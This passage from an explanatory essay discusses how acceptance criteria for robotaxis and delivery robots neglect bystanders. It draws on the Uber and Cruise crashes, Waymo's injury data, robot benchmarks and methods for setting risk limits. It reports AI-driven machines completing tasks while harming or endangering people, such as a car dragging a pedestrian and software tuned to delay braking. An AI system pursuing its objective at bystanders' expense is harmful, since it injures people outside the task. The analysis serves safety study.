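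EU law now lists pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk among the situations for manufacturers to consider. However, its specific duty to avoid a crossing pedestrian applies only up to 60 km/h, and Uber's car was travelling at 71 km/h. The general duty to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions would still apply at that speed, but tests that stopped at 60 km/h could miss the same problem.

The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of test drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had relied on an attentive test driver to make up for unfinished software, so the driver's attention should have been an acceptance criterion too.

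### Cruise's crash in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her before it stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

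The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for the boards of Cruise and General Motors, and published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was designed to pull out of traffic. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view the whole time, but the system didn't detect that she was under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and investigated before driving on.

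Few drivers could have avoided the first impact, so a criterion about collision avoidance doesn't address the worst failure in this crash. The criteria should have required the car to stay still after hitting a person, or after any collision it couldn't identify, until a human had checked that nobody was underneath or in the way. The sidewalk robots that drove off in Arizona and Jersey City needed a similar rule.

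A "minimal risk condition" is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. Pulling over is often a good way to reach it, because a car left in a traffic lane is a hazard to others. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher who led the drafting of UL 4600, argued in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that this strategy is inadequate in complex situations. The crash he analyzed supports that view, because pulling over reduced the risk to traffic but made things far worse for the woman under the car.

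The EU regulation might not prevent a repeat of the Cruise accident. It says that after an accident the car must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition, and must not resume normal operation until its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that it is in a safe state. Read literally, this allows the car to resume after self-checks alone. Cruise's car had working brakes, steering and sensors, so checking them would not have revealed the woman trapped underneath. An approval authority could address this by running the test with a dummy wedged under the car.

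Test mileage would probably not have exposed this problem. When Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a company would have a 99.5% chance of completing California's 50,000-mile stage without such a crash. To find the problem in testing, someone had to think of the situation and test for it.

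California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise employees had tried to show regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not told them that the car dragged the pedestrian. An authority that relies on a company's safety case also needs the company to report evidence that contradicts that case.

### How often Waymo's cars injure pedestrians and cyclists

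The best evidence that driverless cars can protect bystanders comes from Waymo, which compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone. The reduction was larger for crashes that injured pedestrians or cyclists.

| Crashes that injured | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
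|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| A cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| A motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Anyone | About 180 | About 1,020 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation that uses Waymo's counts and treats the human benchmark as exact. They are wide for cyclists and motorcyclists because the counts are small, but even their lower ends are large reductions. An earlier Waymo analysis, at 56.7 million miles, found similar reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists. The mileage has grown nearly fivefold since then.

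The benchmark is the rate at which human-driven passenger vehicles have injury crashes on surface streets in the counties Waymo serves. It is adjusted for the areas where Waymo's cars drive most, because busy streets are more dangerous. Waymo also raises the human figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That correction is uncertain and may differ between cities. But without it, the reductions would still be about 89% for pedestrians and 80% for cyclists, so it can't explain most of the result.

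A percentage reduction in crashes also depends on how often human drivers crash. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but the reduction is only 71% in Phoenix, compared with 90% in San Francisco, because human drivers in Phoenix crash much less often. A city that wants to know how many people will get hurt needs the rate per mile as well as the percentage.

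Waymo's cars are very probably safer for pedestrians than the drivers they replace. But the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, whereas Britain's law and the UN rules use a careful or competent driver as the standard. The 93% reduction is large enough that Waymo's cars may well be safer than careful drivers too, but there are no public data on how many pedestrians such drivers injure per mile to confirm this.

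Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, to match the way police records count vehicles. If a cyclist swerves around a stopped Waymo and falls without touching it, the fall isn't counted. The human benchmark leaves out these falls too, so the comparison is still fair, but it doesn't measure whether driverless cars cause more or fewer injuries of this kind than human drivers do.

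The figures also exclude freeways and come from cities that get hardly any snow. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Its results combine many releases of the software, and a good average over several years can't show that the next release will be safe. Waymo uses the release criteria to decide whether a version is safe enough, and the crash record to check that decision afterwards.

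Waymo chose the methods, but outsiders can check the results because it publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes, which researchers can match to federal reports. In its own study of four cities, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, found 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people typically report to the police, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 82% because it includes crashes without injuries. The institute also found that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

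## Why task completion crowds out the safety of people nearby

Waymo publishes how many pedestrians its cars injure. Delivery companies mostly publish deliveries and miles, and the usual warehouse criteria mostly cover output. There are several plausible reasons why buyers, cities and researchers measure task completion more readily than harm to bystanders, and each would need a different remedy.

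### Four outcomes instead of two

A task-completion rate counts each trial as a success or a failure. If testers also record whether the robot broke a safety limit, each trial has four possible outcomes.

In the invented city's trial, the robot delivered 980 of 1,000 parcels and injured nobody. Suppose an observer followed every trip and found that the robot touched someone or forced them off the sidewalk on 12 of the completed deliveries and 3 of the failed ones. If the city treats both as breaking a safety limit, the results look like this:

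| | No safety limit broken | Safety limit broken |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | Safe success: 968 | Unsafe success: 12 |
| Parcel not delivered | Safe failure: 17 | Unsafe failure: 3 |

A delivery robot can fail safely, by turning back at a flooded underpass without bothering anyone, or unsafely, by forcing a woman off the kerb and then getting stuck. It can also succeed unsafely, by forcing her off the kerb and delivering the parcel on time, in which case the customer will probably never know what happened to her.

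The safe-success rate is the share of all trials in which the robot finished the job and broke no safety limit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI-controlled robots, recommends it as the main joint measure of capability and safety. Here it is

968 ÷ 1,000 = 96.8%,

compared with a completion rate of 98.0%. Both are above the city's 95% pass mark, and the difference looks trivial. But the completion rate hides 15 unsafe trials. At the same rate, the planned fleet would have about 5,500 unsafe trips a year.

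The safe-success rate is also flawed, because it counts a late parcel the same as a toddler pushed into the road. The 32 trials that weren't safe successes could have been 32 undelivered parcels or 32 people forced off the sidewalk. The survey therefore recommends also reporting the other outcomes and the severity of the violations. A large number of safe failures can mislead too. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, warns that a robot can accumulate them by hardly touching anything.

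A robot can complete its task unsafely even when its engineers built what the city asked for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) points out that an objective covering only one aspect of the environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. Its example is a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. Similarly, if a robot is built only to deliver parcels, its objective gives no weight to avoiding people unless they delay the parcel. The paper doesn't explain why those who write acceptance criteria leave people out.

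### People who sign nothing

One explanation is that bystanders aren't party to the contract. If parcels don't arrive, the buyer complains and the supplier may not get paid, but neither company loses anything straight away when a stranger has to step into the gutter. Economists call harm to someone outside a deal a negative externality. Liability law should make companies compensate people for some of this harm, but a person who stepped into the gutter and wasn't hurt has little to sue for.

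The evidence we have from contracts fits this explanation. The German acceptance forms for warehouse trucks concentrate on output, and the people who usually sign for a new machine all work for the companies involved. Trudy Perez, the parking attendant in Arizona, had no say in Starship's agreement with the university, and she sued almost three years after the robot knocked her down.

But warehouses are also the main evidence against this explanation. Their contracts are between companies too, yet testers check whether the trucks detect people, because a safety standard requires it. Los Angeles is supposed to represent its pedestrians, but its permit rules didn't require a test with any. So being outside the contract makes people easier to overlook, but a law can protect them anyway, and a public authority can overlook them too. The incidents are consistent with the explanation but don't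 show that anyone left out a criterion for this reason, which drafts of the contracts might show.

### What a short trial can measure

Completion is also much easier to measure. After 1,000 trips, the city knows the robot's completion rate to within about one percentage point. Injuries are too rare to estimate their rate reliably from a trial of that size, just as California's 50,000 test miles are too few to estimate reliably how often a driverless car will injure pedestrians. An official who needs a number by the end of the month will therefore get a completion rate rather than an injury rate.

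This explains why trials rarely measure injury rates, but not why they leave out contact and near misses, which can be common enough to count. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) describes a real trial in which a wheeled robot travelled four routes of 20 to 400 metres, by day and by night, and a pedestrian walked across its path twice on each route. With the best software, the robot's success rate was 90% for reaching the goal but only 76% for avoiding the pedestrian. With an older program, the rates were 55% and 18%.

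These percentages are rough because there were so few encounters, but they show that the robot wasn't ready for a busy sidewalk. The researchers needed less than 500 metres of route to find this out. Some of the documented accidents would have been just as easy to test for, since checking whether a robot reverses into a padded dummy, for example, takes minutes.

### When each safeguard relies on another

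A hazard can also go untested because everyone assumes someone else has dealt with it. The standards make this easy because the warehouse truck standard refers trucks in public zones to ISO 13482, whose second edition leaves most sidewalk delivery robots to an unfinished IEC standard.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) find a similar problem in the standards for cars. Engineers normally argue that a machine is safe within certain conditions, and they often rely on a human operator to keep it there, as a pilot is expected to avoid extreme weather. A driverless car has no operator on board. Koopman and Widen argue that the definition of safety must therefore include keeping the car within those conditions, called its operational design domain, and responding safely if it is suddenly outside them.

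These gaps exist, but no published account of the accidents traces an injury to a company's reliance on the wrong standard, so that part of the explanation is still conjecture.

There is better evidence that safeguards within one company can depend too much on each other. Uber relied on the employee in the driver's seat to make up for the software's weaknesses, but the software left her about a second to do so. In Chicago, the remote operator who might have spotted the hard-to-see glass instead steered Coco's robot through the bus shelter. An acceptance test that examined the software and the human supervisor separately could have missed both problems.

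### What research benchmarks reward

Researchers compare robots on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common score. If the score is a success rate, a team gains by finishing more tasks and may gain nothing by finishing them more gently. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of work on robot arms, concludes that mainstream benchmarks put capability before safety. Research papers often leave out safety too. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) looked for counts of safety events, human interventions and recoveries in the publications on nine groups of methods, and couldn't identify them for seven of the groups.

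A robot can have a high success rate and still collide often. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a simulation in which collisions didn't end the run, so a robot arm could reach its goal by going through a pillar. Its success rate could stay near 100% even if it collided in 80% of runs.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 AI models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It left the simulated tasks unchanged but added safety limits, for example on contact force and on moving unrelated objects. On tabletop tasks, the fifteen models with success rates above 90% broke a limit in 18% to 28% of runs. On kitchen tasks, the model with the highest success rate ranked sixth of nine on safety. The scenes contained no people, so the results don't measure how often robots using these models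 would hurt anyone.

Researchers are starting to measure safety more often. Of ten benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 that measure it in some form, at least eight record collisions, contact or distance. This share is very probably lower among all benchmarks, since these ten all measure safety.

Only four of the ten clearly record collisions with people or distance from them. *RESONATE* (2026) tests real robots. *HA-VLN 2.0* (2025) has robots follow spoken-style directions through buildings with people in them. *SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a sidewalk simulation built partly with staff of the delivery company Coco. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on an indoor navigation contest.

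| Benchmark | What it records about people | Role in the main result |
|---|---|---|
| *HA-VLN 2.0* | Collisions within 1 m of a person | A run with any collision can't count as a success |
| *RESONATE* | Time the robot spends in four zones around people | Listed beside the success rate |
| RoboSense contest (Kong and colleagues) | Collisions with people; time spent at least 0.5 m from everyone | Distance makes up 30% of the score; collisions have no weight of their own |
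| SidewalkBench (Liu and colleagues) | Collisions with pedestrians; closest distance in successful runs | In an appendix; the main table gives success rates |

None of these four includes a score for how hard the robot hits a person. Fan and colleagues measure contact force, but only on objects and the robot.

Of the other benchmarks, *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* (2025) gives a single figure for collisions. *RoboPRO* (2026) measures hazardous contact with objects, and criticises simpler benchmarks for treating a 2 mm nudge of a cup the same as a sweep that knocks it off the table. A count of contacts with people has the same weakness if it doesn't distinguish a brushed sleeve from a broken hip. MANIGUARD and *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) both report the four outcomes.

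The RoboSense contest shows how much the scoring formula matters. The winning robot reached its goal in 66.0% of runs and collided with a person in 32.4%. It also stayed at least half a metre from everyone 86.3% of the time, which is possible because a collision takes only a moment. The team with the lowest collision rate, 30.8%, came seventh of nine. Collisions probably counted as failed runs, because the success and collision rates never add up to more than 100%. If so, hitting someone hurt a team's score no more than getting lost did.

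The sidewalk results show the same problem more starkly. Liu and colleagues tested nine navigation programs, including a version of the driver-assistance software OpenPilot that they had retrained on 1,000 hours of sidewalk driving. It was the best at travelling long distances, but on crosswalks with pedestrians it never succeeded and hit a pedestrian in 99.8% of runs. Another program, ViNT, succeeded in only 0.6% of the same runs but hit a pedestrian in 3.6%. ViNT was very poor at following a sidewalk, so many of its failures may have been dangerous in other ways. Still, the programs' near-zero success rates don't show the very large difference in how often they hit people. These rates aren't predictions for real streets, because the researchers scripted the pedestrians so that the robot had to react.

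Averaging only over successful runs can also hide risks to people nearby. Liu and colleagues calculate the closest distance to a pedestrian this way. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) does the same for its social measures, to separate people's comfort from the difficulty of the task. That aim is reasonable, but the method excludes failed runs, in which the robot may have come closest to people. The paper does report collisions with people separately, over all runs.

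*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) includes a better measure, a yielding score, which is the share of time a robot correctly gives way when somebody is in front of it. Washington could use a similar score to test compliance with its rule that delivery robots must always yield.

Ranking by success is therefore well documented, although the practice is changing. Its effect on robots in service is conjecture. None of the accident reports shows that a company chose its software from a benchmark ranking, and companies have commercial reasons to care about completion regardless of benchmarks.

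### What stopping costs

Stopping for people takes time, and a robot that waits too long may miss its deadline. Suppose the invented city tries a second, more cautious robot, which delivers 972 parcels, 2 of them unsafely. Its completion rate is lower than the first robot's (97.2% versus 98.0%), but its safe success rate is higher (97.0% versus 96.8%). A city that looks only at completion would buy the first robot, even though it more often touches people or forces them off the sidewalk.

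Uber's crash is the strongest evidence that this pressure can affect a real machine. The company delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms, and it was reportedly also trying to make rides smoother. Braking more readily would have meant more false alarms and rougher rides. The warehouse simulation in which robots slowed down near people showed a similar conflict, since the most productive slowing distance was shorter than the safest one.

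A safety system that can only stop the vehicle can worsen the conflict between task completion and safety. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design for driverless cars in which a simple, verifiable safety layer monitors the AI software and orders a full stop if the software misses an obstacle. The paper notes that the layer's caution can substantially reduce the car's performance even when the AI software has no fault.

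Yet caution doesn't always lower the completion rate. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six published navigation programs in simulated buildings. Researchers commonly let a simulated robot slide along a wall after hitting it, so contact does little to hinder it. Under that rule, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included contact with walls or furniture. When Pham and colleagues made the robot stop at the wall instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

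They then tested five of the programs with a guard that vetoed risky forward steps and steered the robot towards a clear path. Where walls stopped the robot, the guard raised success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 points. Where the robot could slide, success rates stayed the same, but more of the successes were free of contact. Fan and colleagues also found that a model can be made safer with little loss of task success. When they trained one model to prefer safe successes to unsafe ones, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

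How much caution interferes with a robot's task therefore depends partly on what happens when the robot makes contact. A wall stops a robot, so its designers have a reason to make it avoid walls. Pedestrians usually step aside, so pushing past them may be more like sliding along the wall, which doesn't hinder the robot. If so, completion and safety conflict more around people than around furniture. The experiments with walls can't test this.

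Training also affects whether a robot stops for people. In one of Liu and colleagues' scenarios, a pedestrian faces the robot and gestures for it to stop, and the robot succeeds if it stops within three metres. Six of the nine programs never did. After the researchers trained one of these six on simulated examples, it stopped in 49% of simulated runs and 50% of runs in a small real-world test, so its earlier failures were at least partly due to its previous training.

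### When stopping harms people

The strongest objection to treating task completion and bystander safety as competing goals is that a stopped robot can also hurt people. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of driverless vehicles that stopped in bad places. In Austin in 2026, a car stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers steered the car away. In 2025, a food delivery robot got in the way of a fire truck. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets.

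A robot that stops on a kerb ramp could likewise force a wheelchair user into traffic. The complaints from Chicago about blocked sidewalks make this plausible, though they don't document an injury of this kind.

In these cases, a robot that finished its job promptly would have been safer for everyone. The invented fleet would fail on about 20 trips a day. If each failure left a robot standing on the sidewalk for half an hour, the failures would add up to 10 hours of obstruction a day, or 40 hours if each lasted the full two hours that Los Angeles allows after a report. Either total would fall by half if the fleet failed half as often.

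Failed runs can also be more dangerous in other ways. In Fan and colleagues' tests, 58% of failed runs broke a safety limit, compared with 22% of successful ones. A robot that is better at its job will often be safer too, so a low completion rate is a sensible reason to worry about bystanders.

A high completion rate is much weaker evidence that the robots are safe. A delivery robot that holds up a fire truck for two minutes and then delivers its parcel still counts as completing its task. Because successes are so much more common than failures, they can include most of the unsafe trials. In the invented city, 12 of the 15 unsafe trials were completed deliveries. The objection is a good reason to count the harm that stopped robots do, but it gives little support for relying on completion.

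It is hard to say how much harm robotaxis do when they delay emergency workers. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, and that no one had definitively shown that any of these cases hurt a person. The delays still created a risk and took up emergency workers' attention. Harm would be difficult to prove because a patient who dies after a delayed ambulance might have died anyway. The accounts that Tandon and colleagues collect don't establish that the delay in Austin caused a death.

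In the best-documented serious injuries, a machine moved when it should have waited. This was true of the reversing robot in Arizona, the one that crossed on red in Tallinn and Uber's car in Tempe. If the witness is right, it was also true of the robot that entered the bike lane in Jersey City. Tandon and colleagues describe a car that pinned a pedestrian under a tyre after stopping suddenly. That seems to be the Cruise crash, in which the car began dragging the pedestrian when it moved off again. People have also been injured in accidents with stationary robots, including a man in Chicago who needed stitches after tripping over one, but the public record so far gives more reason to fear robots that keep moving.

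Testers sorting trials into the four outcomes therefore shouldn't assume that a robot that stopped has failed safely. If it stopped across a ramp and a wheelchair user had to go into the road, the trial was an unsafe failure. A completed delivery counts as an unsafe success if the robot blocked an ambulance on the way.

Designers can also give a robot better options than a full stop. In Bansal and colleagues' own design, if a plan would break a limit, the safety layer sends that limit to the AI software, which generates another plan. The safety layer imposes its own safe action only if the new plan also breaks a limit. They developed this for cars, but a delivery robot could use the same approach to wait at the edge of the sidewalk instead of blocking the ramp.

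## How to write criteria that protect bystanders

Hardly any robot could fail a city permit condition such as "The robot operates safely around pedestrians," because the condition doesn't specify what the robot has to do or for whom. Suppose a girl had to jump out of the robot's way. The company could call that safe because the robot didn't touch her, her mother could call it dangerous, and the city couldn't use the permit to decide who was right.

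A usable criterion contains a quantity, a limit, the conditions and the evidence. For the invented city's 50 kg robot, it might read: "The robot touches a child-sized dummy that crosses its path 2 metres ahead in no more than 1 in 400 encounters. This applies when the robot is fully loaded and travelling at 6 km/h, by day and night, on dry and wet paving. The company shows this with 1,200 filmed runs without a contact." The quantity is the share of encounters that end in contact. A robot can fail this criterion, and two people who watch the same film should agree on whether it did.

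Writing a criterion that protects bystanders takes five steps: list the people the robot can harm, list the hazards for each group, choose a tolerable level of risk, write the criterion, and name the evidence. Safety standards already contain most of this procedure. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) draws thirteen requirements from standards for cars and other systems that can hurt people, including identifying hazardous events, estimating the severity and probability of the harm, and defining an acceptable level of risk. The standards start with the machine's hazards, but starting with the people is safer for bystanders, because an engineer who starts with the machine will probably picture an alert adult standing in front of it.

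### Listing the people and the hazards

The list should cover the robot's whole route. Walking the route at its busiest hour and again after dark, together with a wheelchair user and a blind pedestrian, would probably produce a better list than a meeting. For the invented robot, it might start like this:

| People | Hazard | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Small children | The robot fails to detect a running or crouching child | A blow to the head or chest, or a fall |
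| Blind pedestrians | A quiet robot crosses their path or parks in it | A fall |
| Wheelchair users | The robot stands on a kerb ramp | A collision with traffic while they wait in the road |
| Cyclists | The robot enters their lane | A fall, with or without contact |
| Bus passengers | The robot crosses on red and the driver brakes | A fall inside the bus |
| Patients waiting for an ambulance | The robot blocks the ambulance | Late treatment |

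The kerb ramp example has a real precedent. In the Canadian magazine Policy Options, MacGregor and Young quote a woman in Pittsburgh whose wheelchair was stuck in the street in 2019 as the traffic light turned green, because a delivery robot blocked her way onto the sidewalk. They also cite a Northern Arizona University study that recorded 40 dangerous near misses between pedestrians and delivery robots over five days in 2021. If near misses are that common, an observer with a notebook could find many of the hazards in the first week of a pilot.

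A robot can also hurt people through other objects. Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that a litter-collecting robot in a park could push over a charcoal grill and scatter the embers, or pick up somebody's medical supplies. They turned their list of hazards into test objects for the robot's camera: a standing five-year-old, a crouching five-year-old, a hiking pole 2 cm thick and the chrome leg of a grill. They included the pole because its owner may fall if the robot ignores it. The robot detected the objects in most cases but missed the grill leg in at least one test, which a trial with a single adult dummy would not have revealed.

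They found another hazard only by standing near the robot, which sometimes turned so sharply that people had to get out of its turning circle quickly. The list should therefore stay open during the trial.

### Choosing a tolerable level

Every moving robot poses some risk, so somebody has to decide how much to tolerate in each case. ISO 21448 lists several ways to justify that decision. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can turn them into numbers.

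"As low as reasonably practicable" means that the company keeps reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. If a €50 rubber cover made a blow to a child's head much milder, the company would have to add it. This rule suits bystanders because it requires cheap improvements even from a robot that is already safer than its competitors. However, the company usually estimates the costs itself, and may overstate them to avoid making improvements.

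A city can also require the robot to be no worse than an existing system. Engineers often use the French abbreviation GAMAB for this rule, from *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). It works well if the existing system has a good safety record and somebody has published it. Delivery robots have no common injury count, and a dangerous predecessor would make a poor benchmark. (A further rule in ISO 21448, minimum endogenous mortality, compares the risk of death from a machine with the lowest natural death rate of any age group. It is less useful for a robot that is more likely to break a wrist than to kill.)

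Positive risk balance compares the machine with the humans it replaces. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the idea to a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 made it a condition for licensing automated cars that they cause less harm than human drivers. A delivery robot that replaces vans could injure several people a year and still reduce the total harm, but if it replaces customers who used to walk to the restaurant, there was very little harm to reduce. The company therefore has a reason to use vans as the comparison.

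Choosing a fair benchmark is hard for cars too. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest. A comparison that ignores the type of road could make a car look several times safer than it is. They also describe hypothetical computer-driven cars with 10% fewer deaths than the average human-driven vehicle, entirely because of automatic emergency braking. The computer drives worse than a human would in the same car, but the braking system prevents enough deaths to hide this. A fairer benchmark is a human driving a car with the same braking system.

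A city can combine these rules by requiring a positive risk balance as a minimum, plus any further risk reduction that is reasonably practicable. This is probably the best choice for bystanders, because with positive risk balance alone, the company could leave off the €50 cover as soon as its robots did less harm than the vans.

### From a tolerable level to a number

ISO 21448 illustrates the next step with an automatic emergency braking system that brakes by mistake. The developer has to set a criterion for this because the driver behind may run into the car. The benchmark in the standard's example is the rate of rear-end collisions among human drivers, and the system may not brake by mistake more often than that. To calculate the benchmark, the developer divides the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 700 billion km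 and 200,000 collisions, that is

700,000,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = 3,500,000 km per collision.

The developer can then apply a safety factor of, for example, 2, which makes the criterion no more than one mistaken braking every 7 million km. The validation target could be a certain distance without any mistaken braking.

Betschinske and colleagues point out that this benchmark is strict because most mistaken braking doesn't cause a collision. They add that it is also lenient, because the system can't prevent every rear-end collision and the system's benefit is therefore smaller than the benchmark implies.

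The invented city can follow the same steps. Suppose bicycle couriers hit and injure a pedestrian once every 400,000 deliveries. With a safety factor of 2, the robots may do so at most once every 800,000 deliveries, or about once every 2.2 years for the whole fleet. Nobody can check that rate in a short trial, so the city has to convert it into something it can test.

Suppose observers find that somebody steps out close in front of a robot once in 200 trips, and doctors estimate that one contact in ten causes an injury. In 800,000 deliveries there would be 4,000 such encounters. One injury corresponds to ten contacts, so the robot may touch someone in

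10 ÷ 4,000 = 1 encounter in 400.

This is the limit in the criterion with the child-sized dummy. If the robot completes 1,200 runs without a contact, the city can be 95% confident that the robot meets the limit in the conditions tested. At one run a minute, the test takes 20 hours in a yard. The limit depends on each of the estimates. For example, if one contact in five injured a child, it would have to be twice as strict. Because the estimates are stated, a critic can see which one to challenge.

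This method deals with one hazard at a time, but several tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable one. Koopman and Widen note in their paper on safety definitions that UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole system. The city should do the same and tighten the individual limits if the total is too high.

### When the total improves but pedestrians fare worse

The invented driverless cars that injured fewer people overall but twice as many pedestrians would have a positive risk balance. The problem is more serious if the same figures are deaths:

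| Deaths among | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 8 | 3 |
| Pedestrians | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone | 10 | 7 |

Koopman and Widen use the term "risk transfer" for such a shift of harm from one group to another. They argue that the public is unlikely to accept it, particularly if the group that fares worse is already vulnerable. They also cite a 2020 ethics report for the European Commission, which recommended that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls.

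Any prediction about whether the public would accept these cars could be wrong, but the fairness objection doesn't depend on it. The occupants chose to travel by car and benefit from the journey, while the pedestrians take on extra risk for someone else's benefit. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a more extreme case in which affluent passengers face no risk of death, but the risk to poorer pedestrians triples.

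The natural reply is that the invented cars save three lives. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves for the view that driverless cars should go into service once they are 10% safer than human drivers, because more people would die during a longer wait. Refusing the invented cars would save two pedestrians, but five more occupants would die. Most people also travel both by car and on foot, and someone who did not know whether she would be an occupant or a pedestrian should prefer seven deaths to ten.

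This reply is strong if the city can only accept the cars as they are or refuse them. Usually, though, the developer could also make the cars drive more slowly near crossings, keep them off certain streets or improve the software first. If slower driving brought pedestrian deaths back to two and left occupant deaths at three, the total would be five. A criterion that covers only the total gives the developer little reason to look for this solution, while a separate limit of two pedestrian deaths would require it. The reply also assumes that everybody divides their time between the two groups, but a person who can't afford the rides and lives on a busy route bears mostly the extra risk.

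Limits per group are therefore the better rule, but checking too many groups can cause false alarms. If a city checked 20 groups separately, and each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64% even if the cars were no more dangerous to anyone. The city should choose a few groups in advance, especially people who get no benefit from the machine or can't easily get out of its way. Koopman's version of the rule forbids only a "substantive" increase in risk, which allows small differences that may be due to chance.

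Some groups are too small for injury counts to be useful. A city may have only a few hundred blind pedestrians, and might wait decades for enough injuries to compare. The city should directly test how the robot behaves towards blind pedestrians, for example by moving a white cane across its path.

### Weighted scores and safety gates

A city with several criteria has to combine them into a decision. Suppose it gives completion a weight of 0.8, and punctuality and safety 0.1 each. The safety score is the share of test encounters in which the robot stopped in time.

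| | Completion | Punctuality | Safety | Weighted score | Safety gate at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.950 | Fails |
| Robot B | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.934 | Passes |

Robot A wins on the weighted score, although it failed to stop in 40% of the encounters. With a safety gate at 0.99, which a robot must pass whatever else it scores, the city rejects robot A and can buy robot B. (The gate of 0.99 is only for illustration. One contact in 400 corresponds to 0.9975.)

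Changing the weights changes how many parcels it takes to make up for a collision, but enough parcels can still do so. If the city moved just 0.04 of the weight from completion to safety, robot B would win. But suppose the city goes further, raising the weight of safety to 0.2 and lowering completion to 0.7. Robot B now scores 0.941. A third robot that is as quick and reliable as robot A, but fails to stop in 20% of encounters, scores 0.951 and wins.

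Koopman argues that a single weighted measure is entirely the wrong approach because it lets some people's safety concerns outweigh those of others. He prefers what the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing", in which an acceptable design must meet every threshold but doesn't have to be the best possible on any of them. Memmesheimer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after three years of testing robots in public places. Their safety experts marked each test as a pass or a fail, and their proposed framework doesn't let good performance in other areas make up for poor safety.

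*CostNav* (2025), an economic benchmark for delivery robots, trades injuries against other results. It calculates an expected injury cost for each simulated contact with a pedestrian, based on the change in speed, and adds up these costs over the run. The total could help a company decide whether a softer bumper is worth buying, but it would be a poor acceptance criterion on its own, because the company earns the delivery fee while the pedestrian suffers the injury. *CostNav* also hasn't calibrated its contact rate against real deployments, so a city couldn't use the total as a forecast.

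The city still makes a value judgement when it sets a gate, because choosing between 0.99 and 0.999 implies a view about how much safety is worth. The advantage is that it makes this judgement openly, before it knows which robot will benefit. But with a gate at 0.99, a robot that scores 0.989 fails and one that scores 0.991 passes, though the difference may be luck. A robot that has passed also gains nothing by becoming safer. The city can reduce this last problem by also counting safety when it ranks the robots that pass.

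The most serious problem is that a robot can pass a badly written gate by staying still. A robot hits no one if it never leaves its depot, or if it stops on the first kerb ramp and forces wheelchair users into the road. A gate on contact therefore needs a second gate on obstruction. Koopman and Widen suggest similar rules for driverless cars, such as leaving the traffic lane when a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, whatever the software's estimate of the collision risk.

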